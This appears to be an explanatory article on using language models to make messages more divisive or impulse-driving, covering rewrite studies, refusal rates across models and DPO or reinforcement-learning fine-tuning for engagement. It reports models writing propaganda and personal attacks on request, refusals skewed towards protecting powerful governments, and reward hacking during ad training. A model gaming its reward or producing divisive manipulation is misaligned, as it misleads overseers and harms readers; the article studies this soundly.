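# Using AI to make messages more polarising or impulse-driving: methods, evidence and policy

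## What it means to tune a message for division or impulse

Tuning a message means rewording it to strengthen a chosen effect on readers while keeping its topic and position the same. Advertisers, campaigners and headline writers have long done this by hand. Now anyone can ask a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, for a version that is angrier, more urgent or better at getting clicks. The two uses that raise particular concern are setting groups of people against each other and getting people to react before they think.

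Take an invented town whose library is about to cut its hours. A residents' group drafts a notice, then tries two rewrites.

- **Plain:** "From 1 March the library will close on Sundays. We would like it to stay open."
- **Divisive:** "The newcomers on the hill never cared about our library, and now their friends on the council have shamefully robbed our children of Sundays."
- **Urgent:** "Sunday opening ends TONIGHT unless we stop it. Share this now, before you do anything else!"

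All three messages are about the same closure and have the same aim. In the divisive version, the blame falls on a group, the newcomers, so it contains what researchers call out-group language, meaning words that refer to the opposing side. "Shamefully" is moral-emotional language, which combines a moral judgement and a feeling in one word. "Robbed" is a loaded word that replaces "close". The urgent version contains no blame but adds a deadline, capital letters and a demand to share.

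Both rewrites also added a factual claim that was not in the draft, one that the newcomers never cared and the other that tonight is the last chance. In principle, tuning changes only the wording, but a writer who wants to assign blame or create urgency may be tempted to invent a culprit or a deadline if there isn't one.

### Division and impulse come apart

Polarising wording sorts people into an "us" and a "them" and encourages dislike of "them". *SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026), a competition for software that detects such wording, similarly defines online polarisation as "sharp division and antagonism" between social, political or identity groups. The competition's data come from *POLAR*, for which Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues (2025) collected more than 110,000 texts in 22 languages and had people label the tactics in most of them. The tactics are stereotyping, vilification, dehumanisation,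 absolutist language ("always", "never", "us versus them"), lack of empathy, and invalidation, which means dismissing a group's identity or existence. The divisive library notice contains at least two of these in one sentence.

People do not agree very well on which texts are polarising. The English-language labellers' agreement was 0.39, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Naseem and colleagues argue that low agreement can reflect real ambiguity, since sarcasm and local allusion depend on what the reader already knows. That is plausible, and it also means that any count of "polarising messages" depends a good deal on judgement.

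A message can also divide readers without the usual verbal markers. Nonea (2025), in *Machine Learning for Regulation of Media Platforms*, labelled news articles for patterns such as loaded questions, hyperbole and one-sided framing, and set aside 16 that were polarised to some degree but showed none of the patterns. Most often these relied on false information, a slanted choice of facts, or an extreme view in a neutral tone. Nonea also separates intentional polarisation from incidental polarisation, where even a soberly written report on a violent crime, for example, may anger readers because of what happened. A statement can be polarising without being wrong. Cosmos' *Extreme online language is bad for science* includes the example "Anyone doubting the science is an idiot", which can be said about sound science.

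An impulse-driving message is worded to produce a quick reaction with little reflection, for instance through anger, fear or a deadline. It doesn't have to target an opponent. The clearest human precedent is the campaign email. *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (2023) examined more than 300,000 messages from the 2020 US election cycle and measured the tricks senders used to get them opened. Some senders formatted the "from" line to make the email look like part of an ongoing conversation. The median active sender used sensationalist clickbait 37% of the time. A clickbait subject line can work through curiosity alone, without mentioning the other party.

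The reverse case is a long, calm essay arguing that newcomers are ruining the town. It doesn't push readers to react quickly, but it may increase hostility more than a message in capital letters would. Division and impulse often occur together, because anger at a group both divides people and prompts quick reactions, but a study of one doesn't necessarily measure the other. Whether either is manipulation or fair persuasion is a separate, disputed question.

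### Four things a message can do

If the residents post the divisive notice and somebody reports that it "worked", that could mean any of four things, and researchers measure each one differently.

The notice may have spread, which is usually measured by engagement, meaning the number of reactions such as clicks, likes, comments and shares. For headlines, the standard measure is the click-through rate, which is the number of clicks divided by the number of times the headline was shown. If 1,000 residents see a link to the notice and 14 click, the rate is 1.4%. Engagement is easy to measure but is weak evidence of what readers thought, because a neighbour who shares the notice to mock it counts the same as one who shares it in agreement.

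A message may persuade readers, changing what they believe or favour. Measuring this requires a control group of comparable people who saw something unrelated, because opinions drift anyway. Researchers typically ask both groups to rate their agreement on a numbered scale, then compare the results.

A message may have mobilised people, meaning it got them to act, and often these people already agreed with it. The evidence for this is behaviour, such as signatures, donations and letters to the council. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both persuasion and action in nearly 15,000 British adults. AI models talked with participants about a real petition, while a control group chatted with a model about something neutral. Participants rated their support on 7-point scales. A signature counted only if the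 person went to a separate website, entered a name and email address and pressed the button.

In the second of their two experiments, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. More important here, a conversation's effect on opinion did not predict its effect on signing. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, or practically zero. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among those who had. These were conversations of about seven minutes with paid participants, so the numbers do not carry over to a single post. But even for a single post, a survey that finds no change in opinion cannot rule out that the message brought a crowd to a council meeting.

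Finally, it may have made readers more hostile. Political scientists call dislike of the opposing side affective polarisation. It differs from disagreement about policy, since two neighbours can disagree about Sunday opening and still like each other. Researchers usually measure it with the feeling thermometer, a survey question on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They often take the gap between people's ratings of their own side and of the other. In the library case, researchers would ask long-standing residents how warmly they feel towards the newcomers, and compare those who read the divisive notice with those who read the plain one.

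Few experiments collect all four measures, though some collect several. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), participants read charity appeals written by people and by a model. They rated how persuasive each one seemed, could press Like or Dislike, and could give away part of a ten-cent bonus. The persuasiveness rating is a fifth measure, an opinion about the message that is easy to mistake for evidence that the message persuaded someone.

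Making a message more divisive might make it less persuasive. In a simulation, *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) took a post in favour of remote work and added one sentence saying that anyone who thought otherwise "just isn't paying attention". The post's stance stayed the same, but among simulated readers who disagreed, the share moving towards the writer's view fell from 53% to 27%. The readers were language models, so this is only a hypothesis about people.

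### Model, prompt and fine-tuning

A language model is a program that has learned patterns from an enormous amount of text and uses them to produce new text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build one. In pre-training, the long and expensive first stage, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of its internal connections) whenever it makes mistakes. The resulting model has broad knowledge of language but isn't specialised for any task.

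A prompt is whatever the user submits, such as a question, an instruction or a draft to rewrite. It does not change the model's weights, so the next user gets the same model. If the residents' group pastes in its notice and asks for a friendlier version, the model applies what it already learned.

Fine-tuning changes an existing model's weights by training it further for a particular purpose. It has two main forms. A developer can give the model examples to imitate, such as a thousand old notices that did well, or let it produce text and reward the outputs that score highly on some measure. Fine-tuning can be cheap compared with pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model.

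A message can be tuned for division directly or indirectly. Direct tuning means asking the AI for more emotion, hostility or urgency. Indirect tuning means asking or training it to increase engagement, votes or clicks, which may produce division as a by-product.

### From draft to publication

Someone gives a model a draft, or just a list of facts, along with an instruction. The model returns one or many rewrites, and someone picks one and publishes it.

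*Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) distinguishes plain paraphrase, rewriting with a subtle persuasive effect, rewriting with an intensified one, and open-ended generation. In open-ended generation, the model chooses its own arguments, so any effect a study finds may come from those arguments rather than the wording.

Choosing among AI-generated drafts gets less attention than rewriting and may matter as much. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), ordinary AI writing help made writers' political stances look more extreme to readers, which the writers objected to. Instructing the model to avoid this did not significantly reduce the effect, but having it generate several candidate paragraphs and then ranking them did. The researchers used ranking to moderate the text, but someone who ranked the same candidates by hostility would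 presumably get the opposite result.

That study also shows that a model's rewrite has a slant even when nobody asks for one, and these slants vary. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models asked for a general revision of an essay added emotional words, especially positive ones. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, found that polishing removes hostility. For every tenth of a message that the model rewrote, readers lost 9.7% of the signal that tells them how toxic the original was. These findings are compatible, since a text can become more courteous, more upbeat and more one-sided at once. A fair test of tuning therefore compares the divisive rewrite with an ordinary AI rewrite as well as with the human draft. Otherwise, researchers will attribute to the instruction changes that the model makes anyway.

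### What came before, and what a model adds

People did all of this without AI. *When curiosity gaps backfire* recounts an early success of the US publisher Upworthy, which took a video captioned "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" and renamed it "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got". The video drew 17 million views.

Upworthy ran A/B tests, in which a publisher shows different versions of something to randomly chosen groups and compares the results. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021), in *The Upworthy Research Archive*, published the records of 32,487 such tests from January 2013 to April 2015. Writers made several "packages" of headline and image for one article. The website randomly assigned each visitor's browser session to a package and counted clicks. Editors watched the totals on a dashboard, stopped the test when they had seen enough, and chose a package for the whole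 site, usually the leading one. Matias (2024) reported that a technical fault may have spoiled the randomisation in 22% of the tests. Teams that had published causal findings from the archive re-ran their analyses without the suspect tests, and none of the findings changed materially.

The differences in click-through rate could be large. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) lists four headlines for one story about a child and some cartoons, with rates from 0.66% to 1.10%. Predicting which headline will get the most clicks is harder than it seems. *LOLA* (2024) illustrates this with a survey that asked people to pick the catchier of two headlines whose results had clearly differed.

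Writing was the bottleneck when people did this work. Upworthy commonly required its editors to propose 25 headlines per story, and only about four reached a test. A model can write 25 in seconds at almost no cost, then 25 more for each neighbourhood. Campaigns seem to be adopting the tools. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, ran detection software over the websites, emails and posts on X of nearly 13,000 US candidates. Detectable AI content rose significantly between 2023 and 2025, and campaigns rarely disclosed it. The software needs a passage of some length, so the count omits messages as short as the library notice. It also doesn't show whether anyone asked the AI for divisive text.

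Even when variants are cheap to write, testing them takes many readers, and getting a message in front of people often costs more than producing it, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. By the standard sample-size formula, telling a headline with a 0.66% click-through rate from one with a 1.10% rate with reasonable confidence takes about 7,000 views of each. Smaller differences take far more. Robertson and colleagues estimate that one extra negative word lifts the click-through rate by 2.3%, or from 1.39% to about 1.42% at Upworthy's average. Detecting that in a single test would take roughly two million views per version. A large platform has that much traffic, but the residents' group does not, so it will choose mostly by taste, however many versions its model writes.

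## Asking a model directly for more emotion or hostility

Direct tuning takes little effort, but a request for more emotion doesn't specify how the model should add it. To make the library notice sadder, a model could add a sentence about a child standing at a locked door, or it could only replace "close" with "abandon". Readers respond differently to these two edits.

Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, compared four kinds of edit. They started from short arguments on teaching websites, each containing a fallacy (a flaw in reasoning), because they wanted to know whether emotion makes flaws harder to spot. One argument was that ferrets must be wonderful pets, since more and more people keep them. Eight models, from OpenAI and the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, rewrote such arguments to convey anger, disgust, fear, sadness, surprise or enjoyment.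 For two of the strategies the model added a sentence and left the original alone, and for the other two it changed only the choice of words. Human checkers then judged 200 of the 3,840 rewrites. These are the averages across the eight models:

| Strategy | What the model does | Words added | Reasoning preserved | Intended emotion recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storytelling | Adds a personal anecdote | 24.5 | 94% | 32% |
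| Imagery | Adds a mental picture | 19.8 | 99% | 23% |
| Vivid language | Switches to descriptive or sensory words | 8.6 | 74% | 35% |
| Loaded words | Switches to words with strong good or bad associations | 4.5 | 87% | 53% |

The imagery version of the ferret argument added a sentence inviting the reader to picture the animals darting playfully around a room. The loaded-words version changed the statement that people who don't like K-pop are racist to one about people who "hate" K-pop. This small edit changes who the statement is about, since many people who don't like K-pop don't hate it.

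Chen and colleagues report that emotional appeal rose in 94% of cases. A "case" here is the average for one model using one strategy, so 30 of 32 averages were higher than the original arguments' scores. Each average covers only about six texts, and the checkers agreed only weakly on how emotional a text was, with a correlation of 0.2. When two other people repeated the ratings, the rewrites averaged 2.41 on a three-point scale and the originals 2.08. The increase is probably real, but it isn't large.

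The models preserved the reasoning 89% of the time. They did worst with vivid language, where about a quarter of the rewrites changed the claim or the evidence as well as the wording. A rewrite can also preserve the reasoning but include invented details. One original argument was that paranormal activity is real because the writer had experienced it. The storytelling version kept that reasoning but invented a trip with friends to a haunted hotel, where they "captured some compelling evidence".

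The third figure, 74%, is how often people perceived a different emotion from the intended one, although the match rates in the paper's appendix average out to a mismatch of about 64%. Either way, the models missed the intended emotion more than half the time, but they did better than the 14% match rate expected from random guessing among seven options. Someone who asks for fear may well get text that reads as sad, or as having no particular emotion.

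### Effects on readers

For the main experiment, Chen and colleagues dropped vivid language, because it damaged the reasoning too often, and kept the four models that had performed best. They tested 1,000 arguments, 200 originals and 800 rewrites. Three people read each argument, picked the fallacy it contained from a list of five or "none", then named the emotion they felt most strongly and rated how convincing the argument was from 1 to 5.

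Readers marked about 91% of the original arguments as fallacious and about 86% of the emotional ones. Every argument in the set was fallacious, so these percentages are also the readers' accuracy on the yes-or-no question. Their accuracy was 5.5% lower, in relative terms, for the emotional arguments.

Naming the right fallacy is harder, and the researchers scored it with F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. Suppose a set contains 40 personal attacks, and readers apply that label to 50 arguments, 30 of them correctly. Precision, the share of labels that are right, is 30/50 or 0.6. Recall, the share of real cases that readers caught, is 30/40 or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

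F1 = 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

Averaged over the categories, F1 was 0.563 for the original arguments and about 0.48 for the emotional ones, a relative drop of 14.5%. The lowest score, 0.380, came from Qwen3-32B using loaded words. Loaded words lowered F1 the most with three of the four models, even though they added the least text. Chen and colleagues suggest that an extra sentence leaves the original flaw easy to see, whereas swapped words are spread throughout the flawed reasoning.

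The emotional versions were hardly more convincing than the originals. Ratings rose by only 0.04 standard deviations, and most ratings in the whole study were the lowest possible. Storytelling scored best. Loaded words, the edit that most often hid the type of flaw, scored slightly below the originals. The arguments were weak, though, and stronger ones might give a different result.

Readers' own feelings predicted their responses better than the emotion the text was meant to evoke. Readers who reported fear or sadness did worse at naming fallacies than readers who felt no emotion (0.28 and 0.34 against 0.44), and they found the arguments more convincing. Readers who reported anger or disgust found the arguments less convincing than those who felt no emotion, which counts against the assumption that angrier messages are stronger. These are correlations, though, and a reader who already accepts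 that something is dangerous is more likely to feel afraid while reading about it.

The experiment is decent evidence that emotional rewording can obscure what is wrong with an argument. It is weaker evidence that readers reasoned worse, because the set contained no sound arguments. Readers who had become more generous would also have marked fewer arguments as flawed, and only a mix of sound and flawed arguments could separate the two explanations. Agreement among the readers on fallacies ranged from almost none to moderate, depending on the group. The experiment also had no ordinary AI rewrite for comparison, and it did not measure whether anyone changed their mind, shared anything or came to dislike a group.

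*Emotional Reframing of Economic News using a Large Language Model* (2024), an earlier experiment, did measure what readers felt. In it, 200 people each read three economic news articles from the *Washington Post*. ChatGPT-4 had rewritten some of them to sound angry, fearful or hopeful, and a human journalist had prepared a neutral version. The angry and fearful versions produced stronger negative emotions than the neutral one, while the hopeful version had little effect. Readers' trust in the articles barely varied between versions. Because the emotional versions came from a model and the neutral one from a person, the differences may partly reflect who wrote the text. The hopeful rewrites make this somewhat less likely, since they also came from the model but changed readers' emotions little.

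### More emotion is not the same as more hostility

Asking a model for emotion is a poor way to get anger. In *Mind What You Ask For*, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025) had twelve models write persuasive arguments on subjects such as abortion, the death penalty and illegal immigration. They asked for emotional arguments in some prompts, rational ones in others, and no particular style in the rest. They then ran the answers through software that counts words in psychological categories.

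Asking for emotional arguments produced more emotional words overall, especially words of anxiety and sadness, but not more angry words. The rational arguments contained more angry words than the emotional ones, and for most models the arguments with no requested style contained the most. In nearly every model, the emotional arguments also sounded more positive than negative. Word counts don't show whom an angry word is aimed at, or whether it is aimed at anyone, so these results are weak evidence about hostility towards a group. They do fit what Chen and colleagues found about models failing to convey the intended emotion.

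The emotional arguments had more all-or-nothing wording and more expressions of certainty. People labelled such absolutist language as one of the polarising tactics in the POLAR data. A writer who asks for warmth or sadness could therefore get a text that admits fewer exceptions than the draft did.

Urgency was rare in the emotional and rational answers. Four researchers read 517 of them, looking for six classic techniques of influence. They found appeals to what other people do in 59% of the answers, and scarcity, the suggestion that something is running out, in 8.3%. Scarcity is the technique closest to the library notice's "TONIGHT", and models seem to use it rarely unless asked specifically for urgency.

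In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) asked three models to write propaganda from one-sentence theses taken from real news articles. They trained one classifier to recognise propaganda and others to find particular techniques, then compared the results with human propaganda. The propaganda classifier labelled 99% of the articles from GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 as propaganda, and 77% of those from Llama 3.1. The baseline rates, when the same models were told to write ordinary articles, were 0%, 24.5% and 14.4% respectively.

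The models used some techniques more than human propagandists did, and others less. All three used more loaded language, exaggeration and flag-waving (appeals to national or group feeling). GPT-4o appealed to fear about four times as often as the humans did, and Mistral about twice as often. Llama used name-calling, the technique closest to plain hostility, about a third as often as the humans and Mistral about half as often, while GPT-4o roughly matched them.

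The counts are rough. The flag-waving detector, for example, reacts to phrases like "our state" even in a sentence of thanks after an earthquake. The models were also writing whole articles from a thesis rather than rewording a draft. Even so, a filter for insults would miss most of what these models produced.

### Emotional wording that nobody requested

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* compared human and AI revisions of 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised them by hand after receiving expert comments. Researchers gave three models the same drafts and comments and asked for a general revision. The models' versions contained 37% to 54% more positive words than the original drafts, 17% to 53% more words of trust, and 24% to 38% more negative words. The students' own revisions typically changed each emotional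 category by less than 5%.

The same rewrites used more formal, analytical language and 40% to 60% fewer pronouns, so they sounded less personal even though they contained more emotional words. Part of the rise in positive words may be specific to the topic, because the models also tended to make the essays more favourable to self-driving cars.

That nudge matters because the definition of tuning assumes that the writer's position doesn't change. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models improve or draft social media posts on contested subjects, explicitly telling them to keep the voice and meaning of the original. The posts shifted anyway, for example towards supporting gun control and away from atheism. The main analysis covers only rewrites that stayed on the author's side, so these shifts are changes in how strongly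 a post takes that side. A writer who asks for more emotion and gets a more extreme post therefore can't be sure how much of the change came from the request.

Default AI editing doesn't seem to make political talk nastier. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analysed millions of comments in Reddit's largest political forum from before and after ChatGPT's release. Liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative, but toxicity and hostility fell. The drop in average toxicity was equivalent to moving a comment from the middle of the range to roughly the bottom fifth. Comments that looked AI-assisted tended to echo the politics of the post they replied to, which would explain how comments could become more partisan but less hostile.

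Wang and colleagues found no notable link between AI use and emotional content. This seems to contradict the essay study, but they looked at short Reddit replies rather than student essays, and they had to infer AI use from clues such as a comment's length and how predictable its wording was. Hostility also fell in comments that people apparently wrote themselves, so AI editing can't be the only cause. There is no sign that ordinary AI help adds hostility, and Chen and Chen found that polishing removes it. Someone who wants a hostile message has to ask for it, or train a model on a goal that rewards it.

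### How often models refuse

Whether a model complies with such a request depends heavily on the model. *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) tested four leading models by requesting replies that dodge a claim instead of answering it. The requests were for ad hominem attacks on the person who made the claim, whataboutism (pointing to someone else's wrongdoing), or a change of subject. The test produced nearly 24,000 responses to 80 claims. Two other AI models scored the responses, recording refusals and whether a model that complied had added a serious disclaimer or named the trick it was using.

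| Model | Refused, all requests | Refused when the user mentioned running a political campaign | Complied with no disclaimer or label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 100% | 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.3% | 85.2% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.3% | 0.1% | 79.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.1% | 0% | 68.9% |

The top two rows differ so much from the bottom two that an average across all the models would describe none of them. Because of this gap, one company's caution does little to stop a determined user, who can switch to another company's model.

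Which claim a request involved made little difference to how often the models refused. The claims ranged from football results to abolishing the US Electoral College, and the average refusal rate across the four models ranged from 19% to 30%, depending on the claim. The way the request was put made far more difference. Claude refused 38% of plain requests with no stated purpose and GPT refused 33%, well below their rates for a declared campaign. Both refused personal attacks much more often than the other two kinds of deflection, but this may be because only the attack requests named a (fictional) target. Nobody has yet checked the AI judges' scores against human ones, although outright refusals are easy to recognise and the two judges agreed on them 99% of the time.

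Models from the same company can also differ. Jose and colleagues found that GPT-4o carried out the propaganda request almost every time, while GPT-4, o1 and o3 refused it, as did Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Giving GPT-4o a standing instruction not to write propaganda made almost no difference. Retraining worked better, and the most effective of three methods cut the rate at which Llama 3.1 wrote propaganda from 77% to 10%.

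Companies' own tests tend to be narrower. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 100% of 600 election-related prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In simulated conversations about running influence operations, the rates were 94% and 90%. Half of the 600 prompts were harmful requests, such as generating election misinformation. The other half were legitimate requests, such as writing campaign material, where the appropriate response was to help. The test is mainly about deception, which is also what Anthropic's election rules chiefly forbid. A bitter but truthful leaflet from a real candidate could easily be permitted, so a model can score near 100% and still produce a good deal of divisive writing.

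Refusal of extreme content has been moving in different directions at different companies. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation. The latest GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request.

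The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, reported in 2025 that models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were more willing than a year earlier to engage with a range of lawful but controversial opinions. Its researchers ran more than 500 prompts asking for arguments and posts from particular viewpoints. xAI's Grok 4 was the most open, followed by GPT-5. Most models were more willing to write an abstract argument than a social media post making the same case. The think tank tentatively attributes this to posts being closer to something a user could publish. If so, the models are most reluctant to write in the format that matters most for tuning messages.

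Whether a model will write criticism also depends on the target. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), from the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, found that widely used models from five companies were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. For example, the Associated Press' *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Claude would write a pamphlet critical of Donald Trump or King Charles but declined to do the same for Thailand's king or China's leader. In these cases, refusal protected the people who already have the most power to punish critics. A high refusal rate is therefore not always good, and a test that counts only refusals can't distinguish a model that avoids stirring up hatred from one that avoids offending a government.

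The library group would ask a model to take an existing draft, keep its position and make it harsher about the newcomers. None of these tests uses quite that request, and the nearest is Kanke's request for personal attacks. But a mild local grievance with no campaign behind it looks much more like the plain requests, and even the two cautious models accepted most of those.

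## Asking for engagement and getting division as a side effect

In indirect tuning, the user asks for a result, such as more clicks or votes, and leaves the wording to the model. The library group might paste in its notice and ask for a version that more people will respond to. A cautious model has little reason to refuse, because the request doesn't mention an enemy or a campaign. Whether the new notice blames the newcomers depends on what the model has learned about which text gets a response.

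Models learn from whole texts, including traits their developers didn't intend them to copy. If the most engaging texts also tend to be divisive, a model that imitates them will learn to be divisive too, even if its developer wanted only engagement. The same applies to length, invented details and any other trait that tends to accompany engagement.

### A plain request for "more engaging" text

In *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score 13,508 widely shared *New York Times* articles from January 2019 to May 2021. It scored each article from 1 to 10 for engagement (how well it holds readers' attention), and again for polarisation (how politically divisive it is). Each extra point for engagement went with about 1.1 extra points for polarisation, and adjusting for the articles' topics barely changed this.

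The researchers then asked the same model to rewrite every article twice, once to be more engaging and once to be less engaging. These are the average scores:

| | Original | "More engaging" rewrite | "Less engaging" rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 7.68 | 8.99 | 3.10 |
| Polarisation | 5.53 | 5.89 | 3.09 |

Asking for more engagement raised polarisation by 0.36 points, a small shift equal to about 15% of the standard deviation between articles. Asking for less engagement lowered polarisation by 2.44 points, nearly seven times as much, perhaps because the originals already scored so high for engagement that they had little room to rise. Comparing the two rewrites also helps to separate the effect of the request from the slant that models add unprompted. If rewriting alone had made the articles more divisive, polarisation would have risen in both versions.

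The engagement scores deserve less trust than the polarisation scores. The same model that wrote the rewrites estimated how engaging each text was, without data on clicks or shares, and it gave nearly all of its own "more engaging" versions a 9. People also rated about 1,000 of the original articles, and the model's scores correlated more closely with theirs for polarisation (0.72) than for engagement (0.65). In the human ratings, too, more engaging articles tended to be more polarising, by about 0.7 points of polarisation for each point of engagement.

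Cheng and colleagues point out that the polarisation score in effect measures how far an article leans left, because *New York Times* articles run from neutral to left-leaning. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean more hostility. An article can lean further left without insulting conservatives, and the researchers didn't ask readers how they felt about anyone.

### Training on preferred versions

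A publisher that wants engaging text every day can fine-tune a model to write it. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. They first trained it to imitate the "more engaging" rewrites, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for training a model to produce text that a judge prefers.

DPO works from pairs. For each article there are two versions, A and B, and a label showing that the judge preferred A. The method assumes that every text has a hidden score r, called its reward, and that the gap between two rewards determines how likely the judge is to prefer A:

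P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If A and B have the same reward, the probability is 50%. If A leads by one point, it is 73%.

An older approach trains a separate model to estimate these rewards, then has the writing model produce new texts and adjusts it towards the ones that score well. DPO skips both steps. It uses a mathematical shortcut, which is that the reward can be expressed through the writing model's own probabilities. Let π(A) be the probability that the model in training would write A when given the article, and π_ref(A) the same probability for a frozen copy from before this training. The log of their ratio shows how far training has moved the model towards A:

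c(A) = log(π(A) / π_ref(A))

Training then adjusts the weights to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over all the pairs:

Loss = −log σ(β × [c(A) − c(B)])

The number β controls how far the model may drift from its frozen copy. With a larger β, smaller changes lower the loss by the same amount. Suppose β = 0.1. At the start the model and its copy are identical, so both c's are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training then makes A about 150 times as likely as before and B about 150 times less likely, c(A) = 5 and c(B) = −5, and the loss falls to −log σ(1), or 0.31. Even after a 150-fold increase, the model is very unlikely to write A word for word, because the probability of writing any particular article is minute to begin with.

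The division came from the data, as nothing in the formula refers to it. A was always the "more engaging" rewrite and B the "less engaging" one. On average, A scored 5.9 points higher on engagement, as intended, but also 2.8 points higher on polarisation. A model that moves towards the A versions will therefore tend to become more polarising as well.

The researchers had the trained model rewrite 983 articles that it hadn't seen in training. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash for scoring instead of GPT-4o-mini, because the model had learned from GPT-4o-mini's writing. The rewrites scored 2.57 points higher than the originals for engagement and 1.75 points higher for polarisation.

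That 1.75 can't be compared directly with the 0.36 from the plain request, so the two figures don't show that training polarises five times as much as prompting. Gemini compared the competing versions side by side, which may exaggerate differences, whereas GPT-4o-mini had scored each article separately. The researchers had also dropped about one article in eight because its two rewrites had the same polarisation score, so the test favoured articles whose slant was easy to change. The direction of the effect is well supported, because scores from Claude and human raters backed the main findings, but its size is less certain.

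### Adding a second objective

Cheng and colleagues also trained a version that had to balance engagement against polarisation. It used multi-objective DPO, which adds a term to the loss:

Loss = −log σ((1/w_E) × [β × (c(A) − c(B)) − w_P × (r_P(A) − r_P(B))])

A is still the more engaging version. The weights w_E and w_P, which add up to 1, represent how much the publisher cares about engagement and polarisation. The new reward, r_P, is higher for less polarising text. The researchers obtained it by first running ordinary DPO on pairs in which the less polarising version was preferred.

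Suppose both weights are 0.5 and A is the more polarising version, with an r_P one point lower than B's. The loss then starts at 0.31 instead of 0.69, so moving the model towards A can reduce it by less. If A were the less polarising version, with an r_P one point higher than B's, the loss would start at 1.31 and moving towards A could reduce it by more. Training therefore pushes the model hardest towards texts that are engaging without being slanted.

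With equal weights, the rewrites gained 2.13 points in engagement and 0.80 in polarisation. Adding the second objective preserved 83% of the engagement gain and cut the rise in polarisation by more than half. The paper's abstract describes the result as more engaging text that keeps the preferred editorial stance. That is generous, because slant still increased, as the paper's discussion acknowledges. One likely cause is that training began from the model that had already imitated the engaging rewrites, and the formula discourages large departures from that model.

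The researchers then trained nine versions with different weights. They estimate that raising the weight on polarisation from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the polarisation score by about 0.6 points and the engagement score by about 1.1. Because this remedy also reduces engagement, a publisher that depends on clicks may not want to use it.

### Training on real clicks

So far, "engagement" has meant a judgement about text. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), who work or worked at Meta, used actual engagement in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*. Meta's advertising system includes a tool that suggests new wordings for an advertiser's text. The advertiser can pick up to five wordings, edit them or ignore them. The tool's first models learned to imitate a set of well-written ads, but the new one, AdLlama, learned from clicks.

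Meta already had suitable data, because advertisers had long tested several texts for the same ad. The picture and target audience stayed the same, so only the wording could explain a lasting difference in click-through rate. From these tests the team built about seven million pairs, each with one text that had a higher rate and one that had a lower rate. They then used the same σ formula that underlies DPO to train a reward model that scores ads.

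Shown two unfamiliar texts for the same ad, the reward model picked the one with more clicks about 57% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Chance probably explains part of the low accuracy, because some texts had as few as 2,000 views. At a click-through rate of 3%, that means about 60 clicks, and two equally good texts would often differ by ten clicks through luck alone. Wording also may not matter much when the picture and the product are the same.

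The team then adjusted the writing model towards high-scoring ads by reinforcement learning, the older approach that DPO simplifies. The quantity to maximise, averaged over many ads, is:

r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref) − α × length(y)

Here x is the advertiser's text and y is the rewrite. The first term is the reward model's score. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's word choices differ from those of the earlier imitation model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that difference. The last term penalises length, because without it the model tended to write ads that were too long.

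Even with these penalties, too much training made the ads repetitive or irrelevant while the reward score kept rising. The model had begun to exploit errors in the reward model, which is known as reward hacking or overoptimisation. The team used a second reward model and a small number of human judgements to choose a version from before the text deteriorated.

In a ten-week test in early 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to either AdLlama or the best imitation model. Advertisers with AdLlama got a 6.7% higher click-through rate, about 3.3% compared with about 3.1%. The p-value was 0.0296, so if the two models were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear about 3% of the time. The standard error implies a wide range of plausible effects, from under 1% to about 13%.

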